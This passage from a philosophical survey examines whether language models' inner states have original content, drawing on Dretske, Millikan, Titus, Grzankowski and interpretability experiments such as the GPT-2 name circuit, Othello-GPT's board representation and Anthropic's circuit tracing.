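Step 5 comes from Dretske's theory of structuring causes. Dretske had concluded that intelligence can't be artificial, but Grzankowski uses the theory to reach almost the opposite view, that machine learning opens up the possibility of "synthetic, original intentionality". Training could recruit a state in a neural network for some job because of what the state indicates, as reward did for the fruit-gathering creature.

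The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Grzankowski calls plausible but does not claim to prove. A defender of the Microsoft study could say that a system as flexible as a person is intelligent however it processes symbols. Grzankowski would answer that this equates intelligence with looking intelligent. His point about evidence holds even if step 2 is false, because a few hundred good answers are a small sample of what a system would do, and knowing its mechanism helps predict the rest.

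### Titus and the statistical explanation

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, starts from nearly the same requirement but is much less hopeful. Under her Functioning Criterion, a system understands meanings only if the contents of its states help to explain how it works and what it does. Like Grzankowski, she presents this as a necessary condition, not a definition. She sets aside the question of what makes content genuine because she thinks that language models fail at an earlier point.

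Titus distinguishes between carrying information about meaning and functioning in a way that is sensitive to it. People use words systematically, so facts about which words occur together correlate strongly with facts about what they mean. A model optimised to predict words will therefore carry a lot of information about meaning. But it might produce all its sensible answers using only facts about word placement. Titus calls this the Statistical Hypothesis, and thinks we should accept it until somebody finds evidence that it can't accommodate.

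Her main example is a well-known puzzle from psychology. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Bhatia tested the puzzle on three early language models that represent each word as a vector. He averaged the vectors for the words in Linda's description, and the result was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". The models reproduced the human mistake, and Bhatia suggested that human judgement might rely on similar vectors.

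Titus's explanation is that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist". The models can answer the question from this pattern alone, whereas people judge whether a woman of that sort would be a feminist, which requires some understanding of what feminists are.

Titus considers whether the second stage of training could change this, since learning to be truthful might require sensitivity to meaning. People who ranked the answers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were told to prefer truthful ones. InstructGPT's developers reported that it was about twice as truthful as GPT-3 on one test, but nearly all of the improvement came from replies such as "I have no comment", where the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer. She infers that the training probably taught it to hold back unlikely answers. That is a reasonable reading of one model from 2022, but it can't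 settle what later and heavier training does.

The Statistical Hypothesis is harder to assess than the Linda example suggests. For three models that only place words in a space, "it uses word placement" is a fairly complete explanation. For a network with many layers, the same explanation leaves open what happens between the input and the output. Such a network may predict words best by building inner states that track what the words are about. Titus takes this possibility seriously, and agrees that researchers could test it by altering a model's inner states. But she wants them to show that an explanation in terms of meanings does better than one in terms of word statistics, and not only that it fits.

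### Reading and changing inner states

Probing is one of the two main ways researchers find out what a network's inner states do. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the list of activations x by a table of weights W and converts the result into probabilities, p = softmax(Wx). If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact.

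A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. A tree's rings contain information about rainfall that the tree doesn't use. A more complicated probe may also compute the answer itself from traces of the input, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running and let it finish. If a pattern represents a black disc on a square of the board, and the network uses that representation, then replacing it with the pattern for a white disc should change the output just as a white disc on that square would. In Dretske's terms, a probe tests for something like indication, and an intervention tests whether the state has a role in controlling what the system does. Neither shows why the state came to have that role, which a structuring cause explains.

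Grzankowski describes a case in which the difference matters. Two computer models approve no mortgages for Hispanic applicants. One responds to a bizarre and financially irrelevant property that, by coincidence, exactly those applicants have. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. Their decisions are identical and a bank should use neither, but Grzankowski thinks that only the second implements racism. Intervening on the state that represents ethnicity would change the second model's decisions but not the first's.

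### How GPT-2 Small finds a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used interventions to explain one small ability of GPT-2 Small, a model with about 117 million weights. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to the store and then stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". On 100,000 sentences of this type, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average. Because the scores are logarithmic, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

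GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence, replaced the output of one head with its output for a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and measured how much the difference in scores fell. By working backwards from the answer in this way, they identified a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly the following:

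1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has already occurred.
2. Other heads use this result to steer the last group away from both occurrences of "John".
3. The last group copies the name that is left, "Mary", into the output.

When they replaced the output of all the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the original difference in scores. The circuit is only part of the explanation, though. When they disabled the main heads that copy the name, other heads took over, and performance fell by only 5%. They also found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

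If the model works by excluding whichever name occurs twice, it should have trouble when both do. Wang and colleagues put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about the milk, so that each name occurred twice. The model now preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, it preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the problem. (Researchers still use the task to try out new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 Small got 79.7% of its prompts right, and looked for signs of failure in the activations.)

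Grzankowski calls this a "dumb process". Somebody who understands the sentence might complete it by using the facts that John is doing the giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves. GPT-2 Small gets the same answer by eliminating repeated words. Its mistakes support his description. Adding that Mary had a good day can lead the model to have John give the milk to John, but that addition shouldn't change the answer of a model that used the fact about giving. People may use the same shortcut when they read quickly. Grzankowski doesn't rule out other competent ways to complete the sentence, but he denies that eliminating repeated words is one of them.

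### A board inside a network

The second experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the arrangement of all the discs, which a list of the moves so far doesn't show.

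Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves from 20 million Othello games. Each move was a single token, such as "E3". The team didn't give the network the rules or a description of the board. The games consisted of random legal moves, so the network had no examples of good play to learn from.

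After training, the network's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then removed every game that began with the move C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and trained the network again from scratch. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02%, so it hadn't just memorised games.

The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%. A slightly more complicated probe had an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with roughly 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

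For the intervention, they altered the network's activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

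A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they classified squares as black, white or empty. Such a probe was right about 75% of the time, but one for *mine*, *yours* and *empty* was right up to 99.6% of the time. "Mine" means belonging to whoever moves next, so the code for a disc switches at every turn even if nobody touches it. Coding discs this way makes play simpler, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

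Nanda and colleagues used this code to edit the model's encoding of the board. To change a square from yours to mine, they added a multiple of that square's "mine" direction to the activations, x′ = x + αd. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Their result also bears on a problem about content. Philosophers have long disputed whether the state that makes a toad snap at a fly represents a fly, a small dark moving thing or food. Grzankowski suggests that experiments like this one can narrow the options, because reading the content as "black disc" or as "my disc" leads to different predictions about what the probe will find.

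The network's moves depend on more than its internal board. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has shortcuts for positions with few empty squares, where most of those squares are legal moves. But editing the internal board in late-game positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average.

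### Why Grzankowski counts only one of them

Grzankowski thinks that Othello-GPT may show "a real spark of intelligence" and that GPT-2 Small does not. The difference he sees is in what their inner states are about, not in whether the content is original. Training produced the inner states of both networks, and he allows that GPT-2 Small may have original intentionality about the occurrence of words. But it has no state about giving, or about who is doing what to whom, and competence with a sentence about giving involves both. In Othello, whether a move is legal depends on the board, and Othello-GPT seems to have built a representation of the board and to use it to determine which moves are legal.

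Grzankowski's verdict is conditional on Li and colleagues being right, and he doesn't call Othello-GPT an intelligent player. The verdict also depends on the network using the board state *because of* what it represents. The interventions show that changing the state changes the moves, but that isn't enough to establish original content. Overwriting the last four digits of an entry in a computer's register would make the processor fetch from a different address, although the entry's content comes from engineers. Grzankowski therefore needs the history of the state as well. Training plausibly strengthened the connection between the state and the predicted moves because the state tracked the board, since a state that tracked something else would have produced more errors. Neither experiment followed the network through training to check this.

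Titus's rival explanation does poorly here, at least if it appeals only to which moves tend to follow which. No such pattern could cover a board that has never occurred in a legal game, and the network gave the right moves for those too. However, Othello differs from English in a way that makes the result less relevant to the octopus. The list of moves completely determines the board, and a short program could calculate one from the other. No amount of calculation on the castaways' messages will produce a coconut. Grzankowski sees the difficulty, and suggests that what the network represents may be an abstract board and not any object made of wood or plastic. (What fixes the content of such states is a question for theories of grounding.)

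### Larger models

Both networks were tiny compared with the models in use now. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to study larger ones. They build a "replacement model" by swapping some parts of the original network for more interpretable parts that imitate them. The new parts contain *features*, patterns of activation that researchers can label by what they seem to respond to. The researchers then trace which features influence which others as the model produces an answer.

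*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, examines how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a task that takes two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

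GPT-2 Small only had to copy a name already in its input. Here the intermediate step, Texas, occurs in neither the question nor the answer, and it concerns a real place. The swap also shows that the "capital" step can work with a state other than the one the question led to. This is relevant to Ludwig's objection that Dretske's recipe ties one inner state to one movement, whereas a belief can contribute to indefinitely many actions. A Texas feature that yields "Austin" when combined with "capital", and presumably something else when combined with "largest city", begins to play that more flexible role.

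The experiment doesn't answer Titus, though. Texts that mention California and capitals also tend to mention Sacramento, so both of her competing explanations predict the new answer. Distinguishing them would require a case where the facts about a place and the statistics of its name lead to different answers, which is roughly what the impossible boards provided for Othello.

The same study found signs of planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme and helped produce a line that led sensibly to that word. So although a language model emits one token at a time, a state that represents a later word can shape the words before it.

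Other models do this less. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, and found that planning on simpler tasks improved with size. But when given the opening lines of 985 couplets, the models often rhymed successfully while showing little sign of planning ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and checked them on another 200. If a model selects a rhyme before it begins the second line, a probe at the line break should predict the rhyme better than one applied after the first word. Among the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, only the largest in each family showed a clear advantage at the line break. A good rhyme therefore doesn't show that a model planned it. Grzankowski's complaint about the "sparks" study makes the same point on a larger scale. The probes also leave open whether even the largest models use the information detected.

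The methods also have limits. Anthropic's own summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, warns that some of what researchers see may come from their tools and not from the model, and reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. A related difficulty is that some features change a model's behaviour when researchers adjust them and others don't. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) reports that what a feature connects to later in the network helps predict whether it will. Millikan would have expected this, since on her theory a representation's content depends on the mechanisms that use it.

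In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, and a much larger volume of automatic processing underneath, according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. If so, a conversation could draw on both kinds of process that Grzankowski contrasts, with some answers coming from flexible representations like Othello-GPT's board and others from shortcuts like the repeated name. The automatic processing could also have content, since most human vision is automatic and most theories of vision describe it in terms of representations.

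## 2021 to 2026: whether language models have original content

Experiments can show that a state inside a language model carries information and affects the model's answers, but deciding whether that state has content of its own also requires a theory of what gives any state its content. Whether the model's answers, taken literally, mean anything is a separate question, because the answers could be meaningful without the activations being about anything, or the reverse. Someone who copies a Finnish road sign without knowing Finnish has written something meaningful, although nothing in their head has the sign's content. A dog presumably has states that are about its dinner, although its barks aren't sentences.

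### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models' answers have no literal meaning. On their view, words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs, and language models have neither.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had good reason to think she meant the other kind. "Tall" is similar, since a boy of 130 cm is tall for a five-year-old and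 short for a human being. More generally, a string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages, and a speaker has to adopt the conventions of one of them.

The intentions can be very simple. Sita intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", even if she couldn't explain this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models can't have even these intentions. Their reasons are that tokens often don't match units of meaning, that the token for "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport, and that models are trained only to predict the next token.

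However, the point about vectors holds only at the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that every later layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. So "bat" can end up with a different vector after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. If a state like the one after the cave sentence is about the animal and leads the model to write "bat", the model has something close to Sita's undemanding intention. The argument that models' words are meaningless therefore depends on whether their inner states have content.

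### Meaning without a speaker's intentions

Other philosophers deny that the model needs intentions of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen use the case of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable webpage that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was in fact proved by Gödel. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. Her use of the name inherits its reference from other people's use, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's use could too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Borrowing a name's reference therefore seems to require an intention to use it as others do.

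In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod used Millikan's theory of language to do without that requirement. On her theory, people keep reproducing a word because it has helped speakers and hearers to coordinate, and this history gives the word a function that new copies inherit. A model reproduces words that have such a history, so its words can have their usual meanings whatever happens inside it. This also explains why a model's sentence differs from one that an ant happens to trace in the sand, since the ant didn't copy its trail from anyone's writing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the two, and say that in both cases readers only pretend that a competent speaker produced the words.

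A model's designers could also supply the intentions. When a program at a railway station assembles an announcement that the 8.14 is late, nobody intends that particular sentence, but the railway set up the system to inform passengers in English. The company behind a chatbot has a similar general purpose. That purpose might determine which language the chatbot's answers are in, but it is less clear whether it could determine which sort of bat an answer is about.

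Lederman and Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which can produce a meaningful copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* although it intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier preserves the author's text, whereas a model produces new text. They also imagine a community that writes the same strings as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's strings would have the same weights and give the same answers as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistics and not to anything that makes text intelligible.

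But it is hard to see how the two communities could write the same strings. People write "coconut" near "palm" partly because coconuts grow on palms. If "coconut" meant *submarine* and nothing else changed, people would write either different things or many falsehoods. Systematically swapping all the meanings might avoid this, but philosophers have used such swaps to raise doubts about what people's words, and not only language models', refer to.

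In 2025 Anders Søgaard sorted the views in this debate by three choices. One can attribute meaning to models trained only on prediction, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both. The meaning can be inferential, based on how words relate to other words, or referential. Reference can depend on causes inside the system or outside it. These choices allow sixteen combinations, and Søgaard found defenders for only five. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that either kind of system has either kind of meaning, while Mandelkern and Linzen base reference on external causes. Søgaard prefers a sixth combination, in which both kinds of system have both kinds of meaning, and reference depends on both internal and external causes.

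None of the proposals that rely on convention, copying or designers shows that a model has original content. The address in Otto's notebook is also meaningful, but its meaning is derived. The argument about general intelligence concerns the inner states that produce a system's behaviour.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors inside a model that learned only from text can be about anything beyond text. They call this the *vector grounding problem*, after Harnad's problem about symbols. Part of their answer is to separate five things that researchers call grounding. For an inner representation of the word "dog", these are:

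- *referential* grounding, which connects it to dogs;
- *sensorimotor* grounding, which connects it to stored sights, sounds and movements;
- *relational* grounding, which connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry";
- *communicative* grounding, in which two speakers make sure that they mean the same thing by "dog";
- *epistemic* grounding, which connects it to a store of information about dogs.

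Only the first kind connects a representation to dogs themselves. The others connect it to another representation, which leaves unexplained how that second representation comes to be about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to test whether sensory data would ground a network's representations, as many people would expect. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds of someone's life. It would link words to sights and movements as richly as anyone could want, but like a language model, it would have contact with the world only through records of other people's contact. If such indirect contact rules out grounding, adding sights and sounds to the records won't help.

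Their own requirements come from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think text can meet the first requirement because the world its writers live in shapes what they write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from other people, but their thoughts are still about uranium. The causal chain runs through other people in both cases, but that doesn't mean someone has to interpret the state now for it to have content.

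Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that the chain carries enough information, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But a large body of text could still carry plenty of information about what coconuts are like, and that may be all a language model needs.

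*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Such grounding would matter a good deal to the argument about general intelligence. If a model's states are about the world without anyone interpreting them, the premise that current machines have only derived content is false, even if the machines understand nothing.

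### Whether gradient descent counts as recruitment

Dretske's version of the selection requirement says that a system must come to use a state *because of* what the state indicates. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Suppose a single weight, w, connects a state S to the token "umbrella". When S is active, the network gives "umbrella" a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If w starts at 0, p starts at 0.5. Each time S is active, w then changes by 0.1 × (y − p), where y is 1 if "umbrella" came next and 0 if it didn't. When S is inactive, w stays the same.

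If "umbrella" follows 8 out of 10 times that S is active, the average change in the weight at the start is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. The weight w grows to about 1.39, where p is about 0.8. If "umbrella" follows only half the time, the changes cancel out and S gains no influence. So S comes to control the output because its activity correlated with what came next, much as the fruit-gathering creature's state came to control its arm. Unlike in the case of Dretske's thermostat, no engineer had to know about the correlation.

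But the creature tried things at random, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight. Goldstein and Levinstein point out a similar contrast with natural selection, in which mutations are random, but they don't think it matters. On their view, natural selection and gradient descent both set a goal, and with it a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

Training also changes the weights that lead *into* S, so it shapes what S indicates while it gives S influence over the output. Dretske's recipe, by contrast, began with a state that already indicated something. But if S came to indicate rain because this improved the network's outputs, S's correlation with rain still explains why S has its role. In the 2022 paper that discusses Dretske's argument, Butlin concluded that networks trained on labelled answers and networks trained by reward both meet Dretske's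 criteria.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, raises a more serious objection. Teleosemantics earned its credibility from animals that have to feed and flee. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, but nothing bad happens to a language model when its error rises. Whether this difference matters depends on how functions arise. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose account Williams adopts, holds that they can come from natural selection, contribution to a system's own survival, or learning from feedback. If learning from feedback is enough by itself, a trained network can have functions although it has no needs. If something must also be at stake for the system, ordinary training gives the network's states no content, however closely that training resembles the rat's learning in other ways.

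### Tracking text or tracking the world

Even if training recruits S, it does so because S correlates with a word. The function of S may therefore be to track talk about rain rather than rain itself.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" is then wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. To find out which task a system has, Williams asks, in the spirit of Dretske and Millikan, what made its habits persist. In the first stage of a language model's training, the habit of answering "Warsaw" persists because that word is likely to come next. Training would reinforce the usual continuation even if it were false.

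A language model as a whole has the task of predicting text, but one of its states could have the function of tracking the world as a means to that end. For example, a model imitating someone who is bad at geography might first work out the right answer and then give a different one. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that in tightly constrained domains such as board games, prediction alone could select for states that track something other than text, as seems to have happened in Othello-GPT.

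Goldstein and Levinstein describe a more general result by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The hidden state affected how likely each output was, as having a cold affects how likely someone is to cough. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. This makes sense because the best way to predict a process's output is often to work out its state.

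However, people write the text, and what they write depends more directly on their beliefs than on the facts. A state that tracks the facts and a state that tracks people's beliefs predict text equally well when the two agree, but the second predicts better when people share a common mistake. So prediction alone gives a good reason to attribute content about the board in Othello, and a weaker one to attribute content about capitals or rain.

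Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the second stage of training, in which people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, which depends on the world. They argue that training then preserves inner states that help produce true answers by carrying information about the relevant facts, that these states thereby gain the function of carrying that information, and that the model misrepresents when they fail to do so. Williams agrees that this stage gives the system a different task, since training now discourages false answers partly because they are false.

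But human raters can reward only what they take to be true. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward that answer. Cojocariu objects that the selection history therefore gets its link to the world from the raters. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how language models differ from simple industrial controllers. Engineers also tune the inner states of these controllers to guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success there too.

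Engineers usually understand what each part of a controller does, whereas nobody decides what a particular pattern in a language model will stand for. This answers the objection that the model's meanings are borrowed from people, but not the objection that its standards of correctness are. The best reply to the second objection is that raters' opinions depend partly on the facts. Raters reward "Canberra" because they learned the capital's name or looked it up, so the fact that Canberra is the capital helps explain why the model's habit of giving that answer survived. A pupil whose teacher marks the answers is in much the same position. But if every rater is wrong about something, this explanation links the model's state to their mistake and not to the fact.

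Besides using feedback from human raters, developers reward models for code that passes automatic tests and for mathematical answers that a program can check. People chose these tests, but whether the code runs doesn't depend on what anyone believes. This training makes it easier to attribute to the models content about programs and numbers than content about rain.

Coelho Mollo and Millière mention one more source of functions, learning from examples in the prompt, which needs no change to the weights. For instance, a user can give a model a few colour words paired with numerical codes for the colours and ask for the code for "cyan". The examples set a standard by which the answer can be right or wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this learning works like a temporary version of gradient descent, and may give states a world-directed function that lasts only as long as the conversation.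 Cojocariu thinks this case is even more clearly confined to language than the others.

### Maps in the activations

A state might also get its content from its place in a structure, as a dot on a map does. A *structural correspondence* pairs inner states with outer things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. In several language models, the activations for "red" are closer to those for "orange" than to those for "green", which roughly matches how similar the colours are. Gurnee and Tegmark found that along certain directions in Llama-2's activations, later events come after earlier ones and cities line up roughly as they do on a globe.

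Correspondences are too easy to find to be enough. Given any three inner states and any three cities, one can define a relation among the states that matches the distances between the cities. Williams therefore also requires the system to exploit the correspondence, and he splits this requirement into two conditions.

The first condition is *causal sensitivity*, which means that the relation among the inner states has to affect what the system does next. Nerve cells might differ in colour, and their shades might match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The second is *success relevance*, which means that the system has to do better at its task because the match is close. Distances among a frog's brain states might mirror distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. Williams's model case is the rat's hippocampus,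 where individual cells are active in particular places and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. Rats may find short routes by running through this network in advance, which works only if its layout matches the layout of the ground.

There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models turn a country into its capital by adding a particular vector. When they took the vector from a case about Poland and Warsaw and added it while the model was processing "China", the output moved towards "Beijing". But the right capital often rose in the model's ranking without coming first, and in 37% of cases nothing changed.

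The second condition is harder to test, because a match with the world may be a side effect of a match with text. Similar colours occur in similar sentences, so a model that uses only facts about sentences will also mirror the similarities between colours. Chen and colleagues shifted two models' activations away from the pattern for a city's true latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at saying which country the city was in. But both models had only learned to predict text, so on Williams's account success for them means giving probable answers, not true ones. The experiment also didn't compare the map of the world with a map of word statistics.

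Williams proposes to make that comparison using cases where real-world relations differ from the most common word pairings. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the name of its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could push a model's activations towards either the correct country-capital pairs or the most common word pairs, and see which change improved its performance more. The result would be close to the evidence that Titus asked for. Until someone produces it, Williams regards world-directed content in text-only models as a live possibility.

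### What the case for inner representations establishes

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations drive at least some of what language models do, and that memorisation and random table look-up can't explain all of it. On his account, a system represents a feature if one of its states carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it allows robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

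The first condition is weaker than Dretske's, which required certainty. Yetman uses *mutual information*, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H measures uncertainty. The fruit-gathering creature found fruit present half the time, so the initial uncertainty was 1 bit. Its inner state was right nine times in ten, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about fruit.

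Unlike Williams, Yetman doesn't tie representation to success. A map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto even if someone always holds it upside down and reliably gets lost. Yetman leaves open whether a model's states represent text or the world. His four conditions also don't settle whether content is original, since SHRDLU's hand-written states for its blocks would seem to meet them all, although a programmer assigned their meanings.

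Goldstein and Levinstein go further and conclude that language models do represent the world. They argue that models meet a condition taken from each of the main theories of content: the models' states carry information, affect outputs, support sensible reasoning, mirror outside structures, and result from selection. They acknowledge contrary findings. Some researchers think, for example, that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules to turn the board into moves. Goldstein and Levinstein also grant that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of the conditions, but think that language models meet them to a higher degree.

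The survey makes a strong case that language models have inner representations. Its case for what they represent is weaker, because several of its best examples could be representations of text rather than of the world.

Suppose the word "mouse" activates a state M in a text-only model. On Fodor's theory, M means the word "mouse" rather than mice, because M's link with mice depends on its link with the word, and not the other way round. Mice can affect M only when somebody writes about them, so if the word stopped activating M, mice would no longer affect it either. But if people began to call mice something else, the word "mouse" would still activate M.

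One could object that mice affect people only through patterns of light, yet nobody concludes that people think only about light. The usual answer is that mice trigger a person's "mouse" symbol through many different patterns, none of which is essential. Something similar may be true of large models. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese. If no single word is essential to M, it is harder to say what M's many causes have in common without mentioning mice.

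### Whether only conscious states have original content

All these theories try to explain content without mentioning experience. Some philosophers think this can't work, because a state has original content only if it is conscious or suitably connected to conscious states. Searle moved to such a view in the early 1990s, when he argued that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious.

Searle's argument concerned how a mental state presents its object. A person can want water without wanting H₂O, if they don't know that water is H₂O. Searle thought that causes and behaviour alone can't distinguish the two desires, because whatever is connected to water is connected to H₂O. But the difference is clear to the person who has the desire. Dennett raised the same problem with "glug", and a consciousness-based theory has a simple answer to it. Dennett would reply that introspection doesn't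 settle such questions either.

The main difficulty for consciousness-based theories is that the brain does so much unconsciously. In Adams and Aizawa's example of the horse that fell, the listener seems to revise a hypothesis about the sentence without being aware of having one. If that hypothesis has content, consciousness isn't necessary for content. If its content comes from a connection with the listener's conscious thoughts, defenders of these theories have to explain what kind of connection is enough. The theories also give researchers little to test. Goldstein and Levinstein set them aside for a similar reason, remarking that it is difficult to say whether AI systems could have the relevant properties.

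Cojocariu also treats experience as central, but his account does not involve original content in this sense. On his view, a cat stalking a mouse is connected to it through experience but has no representations that could be true or false. A child likewise knows cats before learning the word "cat", and words come to refer when people coordinate them with experience of this kind. Language models have learned only how words go with other words. He concludes that no test in language could distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language. If he is right, the quality of a model's answers could never be evidence for or against grounding.

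### Images, tools and robot bodies

Many current systems process pictures, use software tools or control robots. For Harnad, this is the decisive step toward original content, as long as the system learns its categories from its own sensory input. On Fodor's theory, it also helps a system have original content, because a camera lets mice affect the system without anyone writing about them.

According to teleosemantics, whether a language model has original content depends on its training. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that access to images and having a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that learns to match pictures with captions might represent only patterns of pixels. Likewise, if engineers use a text-trained model to control a robot without changing its weights, its outputs now move things, but the training that shaped its states is the same.

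They see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, instructions, joint positions and records of actions together. They suggest that training these systems selects some states because those states help bring about a certain result in the world. However, a robot that only learns to reproduce recorded actions isn't very different from the network trained on sensorigraphs. The case for original content is stronger when training depends on whether the robot's own actions succeed, since dropping a cup then counts as a failure regardless of what anyone says about it. Such tasks would also make Williams's second condition easier to meet, because success would depend on what happens in the world rather than on which words are probable.

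A model that searches the web or runs a program gets new information through a much shorter causal chain than the one behind its training text. But Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content then belongs to the underlying model, to one component, or to the whole system of model, memory and tools. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. They also warn that a model's content, if it has any, may not match human concepts, since training could favour states that track features people have no words for.

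For Searle, adding cameras and arms to a model makes no difference to whether it has original content unless they come with the right causal powers, and for consciousness-based theories, unless they come with experience. For Dennett, they only add more behaviour to predict. In the table, a text-only model has learned from text and from feedback on its answers, and an acting model has also learned from perceiving things and acting on them.

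| Theory | Text-only model | Acting model | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's causal powers | Not from its program alone | Not from its program alone | Whether the machine duplicates the relevant powers of a brain |
| Harnad's sensory grounding | No | Possible | Whether the system learned its categories from its own senses |
| Dretske's recruitment | Possible, but perhaps only about text | Yes, if results of its actions shaped it | Whether a state gained control because of what it indicated |
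| Teleosemantics applied to training | Plausible after feedback; less clear from prediction alone | Plausible if training rewarded success in the world | Which facts explain why training kept the state |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Perhaps only about words | Easier to defend | Which causal link would survive if the other broke |
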